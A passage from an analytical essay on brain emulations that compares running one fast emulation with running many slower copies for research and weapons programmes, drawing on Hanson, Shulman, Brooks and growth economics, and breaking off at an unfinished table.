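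For a meeting between emulations, moving the slow one to fast hardware is usually better than sending a copy, because the emulation that attends also remembers the meeting and acts on it. For a meeting with humans, only sending a copy lets the fast emulation keep working. At s = 32, a project could use both methods without much loss. At s = 1,000, even a fresh copy's report on an hour's conversation would arrive six subjective weeks after the original sent the copy, so the original would need something else to do in the meantime.

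### Instruments and machines

Some instruments are slow because the signal they measure is weak. Sandberg explains that the more often a sensor takes readings, the less energy it collects for each one, until random variation in what arrives drowns out the signal. Suppose a detector registers 100 particles a second. The random error in a count of N is about 1/√N of the total, so 1% precision takes 10,000 particles and 100 seconds, however fast the observer thinks. For an emulation at s = 1,000, that is 28 subjective hours. A hundred detectors, or a source a hundred times stronger, would reduce the wait to 17 subjective minutes.

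Machines also take time to respond to commands. Sandberg gives this delay as (2/v + K) × L seconds, where L is the machine's size, v the speed of the signal and K a measure of the machine's sluggishness. For a crane 10 metres long that takes 10 seconds to swing, the signal takes less than a millionth of a second and sluggishness accounts for the rest. To an operator at s = 1,000, one swing would seem to last almost three hours. An equally sluggish machine a centimetre long would respond in a hundredth of a second, or ten subjective seconds.

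Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a machine's operator should react about as quickly as the machine's shortest natural period, the time it takes to swing or vibrate when left to itself. In his view, faster reactions would sometimes help but would cost too much. Human limbs have periods of a fraction of a second, and human brains react on that scale. Smaller bodies swing faster, so they suit faster minds. Hanson estimates that an emulation at s = 1,000 would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control, though gravity would seem weaker to it and winds stronger.

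A fast emulation is therefore of little use at the controls of a laboratory whose furnaces, presses and cranes were built for human hands. It would wait even longer for a weapons test to be prepared than for a crane to move. Where a machine needs a reaction within milliseconds, ordinary control programs already provide it. A fast emulation would do better to write the program or the instructions beforehand and leave the operation to a technician or a human-speed copy.

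Transport is slower still. If a van takes 15 minutes to bring a part from 15 kilometres away, an emulation at s = 1,000 waits about ten subjective days, even though it could talk normally with a colleague at the van's starting point. Hanson expects such delays to lead emulations to make things very close to where they need them.

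## What extra speed adds to a research project

A fast emulation loses much of its advantage when it has to wait for people and machines, but research also includes long stretches of pure thinking. The benefit of extra speed in those stretches depends on how much of the thinking has to be done in sequence and how well a group can divide up the rest.

### Taking tasks in turn

Suppose a project has ten independent tasks, each a year's work for one person. Ten emulations at human speed take one task each and all finish at the end of the year. One emulation at s = 10 does the tasks in order and also finishes the last at the end of the year, but it finishes the first after about five weeks and the average task after 0.55 years. Early results can save work. If the tasks are to check ten designs, only one of which is sound, the fast emulation finds the sound one after five or six checks on average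 and can skip the rest, while the ten human-speed emulations find it only at the end of the year.

Most projects also contain some serial work, which a group cannot hurry. Let W be the thinking-years that a project needs, f the share of them that is serial, and B the thinking-years per calendar year that the owner's hardware yields, so that n × s = B. One emulation does the serial part at speed s, and all n share the rest. The project then takes

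time = W × [f / s + (1 − f) / (s × n^λ)].

The first term is Amdahl's law again, with researchers in place of processors. In the second term, the duplication exponent λ measures how much extra researchers contribute when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, two researchers achieve twice as much as one. At λ = 0.75 they achieve about 1.7 times as much, and at λ = 0.5 about 1.4 times.

The table shows how many calendar years a project of 100 thinking-years would take on hardware that provides 1,000 thinking-years per calendar year. A tenth of the project's work is serial.

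| Speed factor (s) | Emulations (n) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At human speed and λ = 1, the thousand emulations finish the parallel nine-tenths of the work in about a month. The serial tenth takes one emulation ten years, while the other 999 are idle. Lowering λ to 0.75 lengthens the parallel part to six months, which is still short compared with the ten years.

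Speed wins in every column, and a little algebra shows that it must. Since s = B / n, the formula becomes

time = (W / B) × [f × n + (1 − f) × n^(1 − λ)].

As long as λ is at most 1, neither term in the brackets gets smaller as n grows. The project is therefore shortest at n = 1, where it takes W / B years. A larger group can match that time only if none of the work is serial and λ is exactly 1. At λ = 1, a group of n takes 1 + f × (n − 1) times as long as a single emulation, so even with only 1% serial work, a thousand emulations take about eleven times as long.

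This result depends a good deal on the formula, which includes losses from copies getting in each other's way and standing idle but none for the fast emulation. The size of the fast emulation's advantage depends on f and λ, and there is little evidence on either.

### Brooks's law

Project records seldom show which steps had to wait for others, so f is hard to measure. The best-known account of serial work in large intellectual projects is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, an engineer who had managed the writing of an operating system for IBM. Brooks criticizes measuring jobs in man-months, as if ten people working for one month were the same as one person working for ten. Measuring research in thinking-years can lead to the same mistake.

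Brooks holds that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to communicate, as in reaping wheat. Adding people does not speed up a task whose steps must be done in order, and he says this is true of many software tasks because debugging is sequential. If people can divide the work but must coordinate each part with every other part, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that have to communicate, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand.

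Brooks gives the example of three programmers who have four months for a job of twelve man-months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine man-months of work and two months to do it. The manager therefore needs 4.5 people and adds two. One of the experienced programmers spends the third month training the newcomers, so the other two get only two man-months of work done, leaving seven man-months for five people in the last month. Brooks concludes that the product will be as late as if the manager had added nobody.

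Brooks introduces his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," as an outrageous oversimplification. If training were the only loss, the law would be too gloomy for his example: five people need 1.4 months for the remaining seven man-months, so they would finish after 4.4 months in all, while the original three would have finished after five. The rest of the delay has to come from dividing the work afresh and from longer testing, and Brooks gives no figures for either.

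Emulations avoid part of the delay that comes from adding people to a late project. An owner can copy a programmer who already knows the project, so nobody has to stop work to train the copy. In Brooks's example, two such copies would bring the team to five trained people, who would finish the remaining nine man-months of work in 1.8 months. They would meet the deadline if dividing the work again took less than about a week.

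Copied emulations still have to talk to each other. If every pair had to spend one subjective minute a week on coordination, each member would lose nine minutes a week in a group of ten and nearly 17 hours in a group of a thousand. Real organisations avoid this by having most people talk to only a few others, but working out who should talk to whom takes time. The book's *Notes and References* give an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year, and that faster growth strains its informal communication. At that rate, a project would need more than 17 years to grow from ten people to a thousand. A state that copied ten emulations into a thousand overnight would have trained staff who had not yet worked out how to organise themselves.

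Brooks offers only a rule of thumb on the size of f. He gives a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing, and thinks sequential constraints affect debugging and system tests more than any other part of the schedule. These fractions don't show that f is a half, because several people can test different components at once and the fractions divide calendar time, not work. But this does suggest that a serial share of a tenth is not too high, at least for software. If f were a half, the thousand emulations at human speed would take 50 years to finish the example project.

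### What economists know about λ

The exponent λ comes from the theory of economic growth. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a different model. In its usual form,

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ,

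where R is research effort, A the existing stock of ideas and δ a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers "step on toes" by duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ captures the effect of past ideas, which may make new ones easier to find or harder.

The two exponents affect the choice between speed and copies very differently. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, progress slows for a fast emulation as well as for a crowd of slow ones, whereas a low λ slows only the crowd.

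Growth statistics do not separate λ from φ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI research, calculates the overall return to research by dividing the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of research effort. In the notation used here, that ratio equals λ / (1 − φ). If ideas grow half as fast as research effort, the ratio fits both λ = 0.5 with φ = 0, where a hundred researchers would count as ten, and λ = 1 with φ = −1, where they would count as a hundred.

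*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), the most cited study of falling research productivity, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues set λ = 1, which attributes the whole change to ideas being harder to find. At λ = 0.75, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as less than a ninefold rise in effective research, and duplication accounts for the rest. They did not measure the 0.75 in the table above, but used it to check that their conclusions hold under a different assumption, which they do. They report no consensus on what λ should be.

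Economists' estimates of λ are lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At 0.2, doubling research effort adds only 15% to output. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) interprets this as a sign that research is hard to carry out in parallel. But the estimates vary widely. Those listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5.

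Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, reach a higher figure by a different route. Studies of industries find that productivity grows faster where firms spend a larger share of output on research, and in their model the strength of that link equals λ times productivity growth divided by the research share. They put the link at no less than 30%, the share at no less than 2.2% and productivity growth at 1.25% a year, which gives

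λ ≥ 0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125 ≈ 0.5.

The bound is only as reliable as the 30% figure. Including government research raises the share to 3.1% and the bound to about 0.74. Jones and Williams knew of an estimate near 0.2 by the economist Samuel Kortum but distrusted it, partly because it relied on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. Patents are a common measure of research output, so the same doubt applies to other low estimates. The patent studies in the 2022 list give estimates between 0.12 and 0.34.

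Taken literally, λ = 0.2 means that a thousand researchers working at once achieve about four times as much as one. That might be true of a crowded industry, but it is hardly plausible for a project whose manager gives people different tasks. Jones and Williams attribute duplication to accidents, as when two strangers make the same improvement to inkjet printers, and to patent races, in which firms knowingly pursue the same invention. A government that runs a single project has no patent race inside it and can prevent many of the accidents.

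Some estimates of λ are also lower because an industry that doubles its staff has to hire less able people. Bloom and colleagues correct for this by weighting researchers by their wages. An owner of emulations can keep copying the best one, so λ could be higher for copies than for people. But it could also be lower, because identical minds are more likely to have the same idea. Bloom and colleagues also expect a sudden doubling of research effort to cause more duplication than a gradual one, and a state that switched on a thousand copies in a week would be an extreme case of a sudden increase.

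None of these estimates comes from a single project of well-coordinated researchers, let alone from copies of one person. Values between 0.5 and 1 seem reasonable for such a project, but that is a judgment. With a tenth of the work serial, choosing a different value in this range changes the length of the project at human speed by less than three years out of about thirteen, whereas raising s from 1 to 10 saves at least nine years.

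### Models of automated research

The same choice arises in recent models of research by AI systems, whose owners can run more copies or faster ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures the workforce by the number of copies that a firm's computers can run and applies a penalty λ of at most 1, so in that model a firm cannot avoid the penalty by using extra computing for speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective computing might provide a thousand times as many copies, each four times as fast and considerably more capable. On that basis, 30,000 AIs doing research at 30 times human speed could become 30 million at 120 times human speed. A reader on LessWrong complained that the paper doesn't justify its figure for diminishing returns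 to parallel labour, which is the figure that matters most here.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) favors speed. It treats insight as serial, so more agents add nothing, but a system that thinks 100 times as fast could fit a year of insight into a few days. This conclusion comes from a model, not from observing research. In a small experiment in *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one, but they cost $280 instead of $92 and could waste effort on similar experiments before they saw each other's results. The experiment did not test a faster laboratory.

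### One mind in many jobs

The formula includes only two drawbacks of a group, duplication and idleness. Hanson puts more weight on the difficulty of coordination, which is why he would give related tasks to one fast emulation. He imagines a very fast programmer, alone or with a few colleagues, who devotes a whole subjective life to one piece of software. He also expects owners to favour fast emulations when projects race each other, and a state with a short lead is in such a race.

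Software is the strongest case for a single fast emulation. A system that needs 40 thinking-years would take one emulation about 15 days at s = 1,000 and 15 months at s = 32. No one would have to explain one part of it to the author of another. Brooks's book, which draws on experience with human programmers, supports this. In the preface, quoted on the engineering website EmbeddedRelated, he blames the special troubles of large projects on the division of labour and calls the product's "conceptual integrity" the critical need. A single author achieves that more easily than a committee. Testing weakens the case, because the emulation has to wait while the program runs. Brooks gives half the schedule to testing, and at s = 1,000 a ten-minute test lasts a subjective week.

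Hanson extends the argument to management and finds it tempting to have one very fast emulation fill the top thousand or more posts in a large organisation. Such a boss could afford to own much of the firm, which would reduce conflicts between owners and managers. A government that already owns the whole project would gain little from this, but it would still benefit from having a single mind that knows every department's plans.

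Constant switching makes it hard for one fast mind to fill many posts. Suppose the boss runs at s = 1,000 and spends a subjective hour on each of a thousand posts in turn. Each department hears from it once per real hour. But the boss returns to each department after 999 subjective hours on other work, about six weeks even without sleep, and has to recall where matters stood. Each visit lasts 3.6 seconds of real time, so the boss can answer memos but cannot hold a meeting with staff who run at human speed. Larger posts and longer visits would reduce switching, but each department would wait longer for its turn.

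A lone mind also has to work outside its field. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) found that scientists who do more interdisciplinary research publish fewer papers, although their work is cited more. The drop in papers was larger in electrical engineering, where such research is rarer, than in the life sciences. But the effect was small, with an increase of one standard deviation in interdisciplinary work associated with a fall of 0.06 standard deviations in papers. Part of this may come from the effort of working with people from other disciplines, which a lone mind avoids. The study also covers scientists who work across a few fields, not one person doing the work of a whole laboratory.

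The formula shows roughly how much inefficiency extra speed can offset. With a tenth of the work serial and λ = 0.75, ten emulations at s = 100 finish the example project in 0.26 years, while one at s = 1,000 finishes in 0.1 years. The single emulation could therefore lose about 60% of its output to switching and limited expertise before the ten caught up. If 1% of the work is serial and λ = 1, it could lose only 8%. Hanson's case is much stronger for projects that are hard to divide than for those a good manager could split into separate parts.

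Learning the missing skills takes less time than one might expect. Suppose the project draws on ten fields, the owner has an emulated expert in each, and an outsider needs five subjective years to master a field. One of the ten experts would need 45 subjective years to learn the other nine fields, or 16 days at s = 1,000. The project would then take 0.145 years, still less than 0.26. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones showing that inventors now obtain their first patent later in life and work in larger teams, probably because there is more to learn, so the learning time would keep rising. The lone emulation would also have lived through 145 subjective years by the end of the project, which brings it closer to the age at which Hanson expects minds to become inflexible.

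### What would reverse the result

The formula leaves out time spent waiting for the outside world. If the example project also has to wait one year in total for experiments, it takes 2.1 years at s = 10 and 1.1 years at s = 1,000, assuming λ = 1. The hundredfold increase in speed cuts the time by about half, compared with nine-tenths without the wait. Waiting makes additional speed less useful, but it doesn't favour copies unless the owner has given up thinking-years to get that speed.

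On present hardware, running emulations faster would mean running far fewer of them. The state with two million H100-equivalents could run a hundred emulations at s = 3.9, ten at s = 32 or one at s = 118, on the favourable assumption that processors exchange spikes only every five time steps. The next table uses the formula to give the length of the project in years at these speeds, again for 100 thinking-years with a tenth of them serial.

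| How the state divides its hardware | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emulations at s = 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 emulations at s = 32 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 1 emulation at s = 118 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The single emulation is no longer the fastest in every column, because it produces 118 thinking-years a year and ten produce 320. Ten are slightly quicker at λ = 0.75, but the single one is at λ = 0.5. If the processors must exchange spikes at every step, the speeds drop to 3.6, 18 and 31, and the ten are quicker at all three values of λ. They take 1.1 years at λ = 1 and 2.1 years at λ = 0.5, compared with 3.2 years for the single emulation.

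The hundred slow emulations do badly in every case. Even at λ = 1 and the favourable speeds, they beat the ten faster ones only if less than about 0.25% of the work is serial. A moderate speed thus keeps most of the benefit that the simple formula predicts, while the further gain from going from ten emulations to one is doubtful.

The owner of the computing could also change how it is divided as the work changes. One emulation at s = 118 could do the serial thinking in a month, and the owner could then replace it with a hundred copies at s = 3.9 for the parallel work. At λ = 1 the whole project would take about 0.32 years, little more than half the time of the best fixed division. This requires the serial work to come in long blocks, because if a serial question comes up every few minutes, copying takes up much of the time.

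The formula also assumes that λ never exceeds 1. Bloom and colleagues mention that the economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, because researchers may benefit from one another's presence. Minds that think differently might produce such a gain, but copies of a single mind are much less likely to. If the computing an emulation needs stays proportional to its speed and a tenth of the work is serial, λ has to exceed about 1.17 for two emulations to finish the project sooner than one running twice as fast. With no serial work, any value above 1 would be enough.

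## What extra copies add to a research project

A research group can spend years on a method that turns out not to work. The formula for the length of a project leaves out this risk, because it assumes that a known number of thinking-years is sure to finish the work. With extra copies, the group can pursue several methods at the same time.

### Trying several routes

Suppose a project could take any of several routes to its goal, each with a 20% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is 0.8ⁿ. The chance that at least one works is therefore 20% with one route, 49% with three, and 89% with ten.

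A single fast emulation can also reach an 89% chance of success by trying the ten routes in turn. It tries about 4.5 routes on average because it stops at the first success, and a failure may help it choose the next route. According to *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999), parallel testing in product design is quicker but takes more tests because it gives up the chance to learn between them.

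On present hardware the two approaches take nearly the same time. If each route takes one thinking-year, ten emulations at s = 32 finish all ten in 11 days. One emulation at s = 118 needs 31 days for all ten, but it stops after 14 days on average. Parallel routes have a clearer advantage when each one includes building or testing, which takes the same calendar time however fast the emulations think.

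### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel research projects at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that they are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

Nelson's 1961 article contains a worked example, which Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design proves good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. If every prototype is poor, the Air Force finishes one of them anyway. Nelson assumes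 that each month of delay costs $1 million.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

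Building two prototypes costs less on average than building one, because the second costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million by reducing the chance of being left with a poor design from 60% to 36%. Nelson had compared only simultaneous prototypes, so Scherer added the last row, in which prototypes are built one after another until one is good. That plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, and building three at once is the best choice when delay is counted.

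A fast emulation could shorten the 20 months each prototype takes in the one-after-another plan, but only the part spent thinking. If all 20 months were design work, each prototype would take 19 days at s = 32. If most of the time goes to cutting metal and test flying, speed helps little and the project should build several prototypes at once. Even then, one fast emulation might be enough, since it could design three aircraft in turn and send the designs to three workshops. Nelson's argument therefore supports building prototypes in parallel, but supports using copies only when several prototypes need attention at the same time.

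Copies make it easier to follow the best schedule for such a search. Scherer describes a case in which each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the owner wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six rounds. The cheapest plan starts 6 attempts in the first round, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. Most projects would struggle to find trained staff for a last round nearly three times the size of the first, but an owner of emulations could make more copies if there were enough computers.

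### Copies of one person share their mistakes

Nelson multiplies the chances of failure, so two prototypes are both poor with probability 0.6 × 0.6. This is valid only if the designs succeed or fail independently. Scherer states the same condition for his own simulation, in which research projects are darts that land at random on a board of 100 possible payoffs. With 100 darts, an average of about 36 hit a payoff that another dart had already hit. He warns that if one organisation favours certain broad approaches, repeated hits become more common and the average return falls.

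A manager can keep the copies from repeating each other's work by giving each a different approach. But ten copies of one physicist have the same training and habits of thought, so they may all misread the same measurement or trust the same bad approximation, and none may think of the approach that would work.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of having a blind spot that ruins every route they try, and that without it each route works 40% of the time. Any single route still has a 20% chance of working. The table shows how often at least one route works when the project divides its routes equally among different people with independent blind spots.

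| Different people | 10 routes | 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 85% | 97% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% |

If all the copies are of one person, the chance of success can't rise above 50%, however many the owner runs. Adding copies of a second person raises it by about 20 percentage points, and most of the gain from adding people comes from the first five. The 50% is an invented figure. People who trained in the same field share some of their errors, so real colleagues would add less than the table suggests.

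The owner can have only as many different minds as it has people to scan and money to scan them. Hanson imagines a competitive economy where most emulations are copies of the best few hundred humans, and expects work teams to combine people of similar age with different ways of thinking. The first state to build emulations might have scanned only one person. If scanning a second cost $100 billion, which Schons extrapolates for a first human wiring map, it would equal almost three years' rent on all two million processors. Later maps should be much cheaper, since the equipment would already exist.

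Once the owner has the scans, ten different people need no more hardware than ten copies of one. The owner could also run the ten people in turn at high speed, so the value of variety is a reason to scan more people but only a weak reason to run them slowly. Giving copies of one person different teachers and specialities would provide some variety without more scans, but the copies would keep the original's temperament and talents.

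### Trust between copies

Similar minds may also work together more easily. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will give up their own existence for the group's aims. An owner could save an emulation whose motives it trusts, test copies of it in staged situations, and inspect the software directly. Every new copy would begin with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, so members would agree to be replaced after a limited time by fresh copies of the saved state.

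A secret project staffed by copies of one person can vet that person thoroughly instead of vetting a hundred people less thoroughly. But if the vetting misses a weakness, every copy has it, so an argument or a bribe that wins over one copy would probably win over the rest.

Hanson expects copies of the same person to know each other very well and to trust each other more than identical twins do now. They seem likely to need fewer words to explain an idea to each other, at least until their work takes them in different directions. Shulman writes mainly about loyalty and says little about whether copies would understand one another better.

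In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson disputes how much shared values would help. Groups with identical values can still coordinate badly, and he thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the gains Shulman expects. Organisations that depend on loyalty also tend to work much better as teams and firms than as nations. But he accepts that copies of one intensely trained emulation would coordinate a bit better as workers. His main objection concerns superorganisms that would span a whole civilisation, so it applies only weakly to a research project, which is on the scale of a team or a firm.

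### Training one and copying it

Suppose an expert needs five subjective years of training. Training a hundred different people takes 500 thinking-years, which would occupy the state's two million processors for 15 months at s = 3.9. If the state instead uses all the processors to train one person at s = 118, the training takes 15 days, and the state can then make a hundred copies. High speed is therefore useful even to an owner who plans to run many slower copies afterwards.

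Training ten different people side by side at s = 32 would take eight weeks. A project could therefore get much of the variety in the earlier table for about six extra weeks of training. These times assume that the trainees learn from books, exercises and one another. If they need human teachers or practice in a laboratory, high speed saves much less time.

Shulman also proposes that an owner could train thousands of copies by different methods, test them, start another round from the best and delete the others. If ten trainees' abilities followed a normal distribution, the best would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Copies of one person would presumably differ less than ten people do, and some of the top scorer's lead would be luck. Hanson likewise expects owners to want wide variation among trainees but little among workers.

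An emulation can be trained once and then copied, which is an advantage over training a group of different people but not over running a single fast emulation, which also needs training only once. Copies do have an advantage if the project draws on several fields, because each can study a different one, while a single emulation would spend decades of its working life learning them all.

### Short-lived copies

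Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that is made for one task and then ended or retired. An emulation might make a spur at the start of its working day, when it is rested, and end the spur before it gets tired. Many of these tasks would take an hour of subjective time. He expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an emulation economy, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three.

The time that people spend not working is enough to account for a saving of that size. An emulation that works 12 hours a day, as Hanson expects, uses two hours of computing for each hour of work, and one that works eight hours a day uses three. A short-lived copy works the whole time it runs. Shulman adds a further gain, since people work far better at some moments than at others. The owner could save an emulation's state regularly and start every copy from the moment at which it performed best. Shulman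 thinks this might increase productivity severalfold for tasks that take under an hour.

This saving changes the comparison between speed and copies, because the thinking-years counted so far include sleep and leisure. The hundred emulations at s = 3.9 produce 390 thinking-years a year, but only 195 of them are work if each emulation works 12 hours a day. Short-lived copies could do close to 390 years of work. Starting them would take little time, since loading a stored emulation takes seconds and a subjective hour's task at s = 3.9 lasts about 15 minutes.

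A fast emulation can use the same trick for tasks that don't depend on one another. The owner restarts it from a rested state before each task, so it works at s = 118 without ever sleeping. The trick fails for a long chain of reasoning, because each restart erases what the emulation has worked out. An emulation that must remember the whole chain has to rest. A slower emulation can save calendar time by sleeping at a higher speed, but one already at top speed can't.

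The fast emulation could still delegate some work to copies. Each subjective morning, the owner saves a copy and uses it that day for tasks that don't require anything the original has learned since then. Suppose rested copies do nine of the 12 hours of work and the original does the other three. At its usual ratio of work to rest, the original needs six hours of computing for its share, so the day's work takes 15 hours of computing instead of 24. This cuts computing by a factor of 1.6, before counting the time the original spends giving instructions and reading the results. The saving is smaller than the factor of two available for independent tasks, and smaller still when little of the work can be separated from the main line of thought.

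Short-lived copies also lose what they learn during their tasks. Hanson points out that using them gives up chances to learn, and in his reply to Shulman he argues that relying on brief copies of one central emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks become better at those tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. Shulman proposes letting an emulation learn what a job requires, saving it again, and then making short-lived copies from the new state. This preserves skills learned before the copying, but a hunch that a copy has during its task is lost unless the copy writes it down.

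The method also depends on people who accept it. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their life they choose not to remember. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, he quotes a reviewer who would regard the destruction of their body after uploading as murder and thinks emulations might feel the same way. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a device that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. An owner could choose someone who doesn't mind, though this would leave fewer suitable experts.

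### How long one mind stays useful

Hanson forecasts that emulated minds will grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries because, he argues, complex systems that keep adapting to particular circumstances become harder to adapt to new ones. About 330 subjective years pass in four calendar months at s = 1,000 and in almost three years at s = 118.

Hanson has also given shorter figures. A summary on the website of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy puts an emulation's useful career at perhaps a subjective century. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he said that an emulation at a thousand times human speed would live through about a century in a month, after which its mind would be too fragile to compete. On that estimate, one emulation at s = 118 would reach the end of its career within about ten months, the time it would need to finish the 100-thinking-year example project alone.

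Nobody has observed a mind several centuries old, and people disagree about why human minds become less flexible. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that biological ageing causes the decline, as neurons die and plaques build up. An emulation would not age this way unless its builders chose to reproduce the process. The reader added that artificial neural networks can learn new tasks by reusing what they have already learned. Others held that experience makes a mind rigid, and pointed out that some outdated scientific theories disappear only when their supporters die.

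Biology and experience could both contribute to the decline. If biology explains most of it, an emulation could work for far longer than Hanson allows. If experience does, a research project could suffer before the emulation becomes uncompetitive, because a mind that has spent sixty subjective years on one theory may be slower than others to see that the theory is wrong.

### Working alone

An emulation that thinks much faster than everybody else is also isolated. Gwern Branwen considers this in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about a room in a Japanese cartoon where two people live through a year while one day passes outside. Nothing can enter or leave until the year is over.

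Gwern concludes that such a room would be of little use to researchers. They could not bring every book and instrument they might need, and one missing part or unanswered email could hold them up for months. Working alone, without discussions in which colleagues catch mistakes, they might follow a false lead for a year or reinvent something standard in another field. A group would help, but all its members could still agree on a bad idea.

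In the same essay, Gwern argues that emulations escape most of these problems. An emulation can exchange messages with the outside world, work on another task while it waits, or slow down to human speed when it has nothing useful to do. It doesn't age as a human in the room would, so it could spend decades studying. The argument is persuasive about supplies and emails but less so about criticism, because an emulation at s = 1,000 may have done a lot of work based on a proposal by the time a human colleague has read it.

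The emulation also can't rely on a steady supply of outside findings. At s = 1,000, 40 subjective years take about 15 days of outside time, so it sees only about two weeks' worth of new papers. It isn't missing anything that others have discovered, but for decades almost every new idea it meets is its own. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. If it makes an error in its third year of work and finds it in its fortieth, this delays the project by less than two weeks of calendar time, but the emulation has wasted 37 years of thought, much of its useful career.

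The worst part for the emulation may be living for decades without company. Gwern compares the closed room to an extreme prison, and observes that people accept weeks on an oil rig or long stays at an Antarctic base if the pay or prestige is high enough. But those stays are much shorter than 40 years, and the people have companions. An emulation that became depressed or lost interest would also do poor research, so this would be a problem even for an owner who did not care about its welfare.

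One or two companions at the same speed would make an emulation less lonely and could criticise its work. On the favourable assumptions used earlier, two emulations sharing the two million processors would each run at about s = 91, less than a quarter slower than one running alone at s = 118. An emulation of a different person would be a better critic than a copy, which would probably overlook the same errors. Hanson expects most emulations to live and work in teams that are created and retired together.

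### Starting again from a saved state

If a mind becomes rigid, its owner can replace it with an earlier version. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of their state every five subjective minutes. A reader of Overcoming Bias compares the rigid mind to an ordinary car that has been turned into a racing car. When someone later wants a truck, it may be easier to start again from an ordinary car.

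The younger copy would know nothing about the project after the date of the save, but it could read its predecessor's notes, written in a familiar style. Suppose each copy works for 50 subjective years, and each successor spends the first five catching up. A chain of 100 years of dependent work would then take three copies and 110 subjective years. At s = 118, the extra ten years would add about a month of calendar time. The delay might be longer, because each successor would have more notes to read than the last.

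Notes omit much of what an experienced researcher knows, such as which approaches felt unpromising and were never tried. A successor may waste time on some of those approaches, but it may also succeed with one that the old copy dismissed too soon, which is part of the reason for replacing a rigid mind. Saving the state later, for example 20 years into the project, would preserve more knowledge but also more of the habits the owner wants to remove. Nobody knows how quickly either builds up, so the owner would have to guess when to save.

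*Critical take on The Age of Em*, a message to a mailing list, suggests a possible way to avoid the choice. The brain has distinct modules for different kinds of memory, so an owner with access to every simulated cell might keep the important memories and delete the rest. That would require knowing which connections hold which knowledge. Hanson assumes that emulated brains are too poorly understood for anyone to make more than a limited set of small adjustments. Shulman expects most experimental changes to the software to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill.

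For the first emulations, a safer method is to keep the old copy in storage and wake it when its successor has a question. The old copy could explain why it abandoned an approach, then return to storage having aged no more than an hour. But it can answer only the questions its successor thinks to ask.

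## Which choice shortens a weapons programme

In a weapons programme, designers decide what to try, staff build and test it, and the result shapes the next design. Emulations can shorten the design work but do much less to speed up building and testing. Whatever the weapon, the timing of these rounds therefore largely decides whether a state gains more from faster emulations or from more of them.

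### Twenty rounds of design and test

Suppose a programme needs 20 rounds. In each round a designer spends two thinking-years on a chain of dependent steps, and staff then take a month to build and test the design. The next design has to wait for the result. The programme therefore contains 40 thinking-years of serial work and 20 months of testing, and one emulation at speed factor s finishes it in

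time in years = 20 × (2/s + 1/12) = 40/s + 1.67.

| Speed factor (s) | Time spent on design | Time spent on tests | Total |
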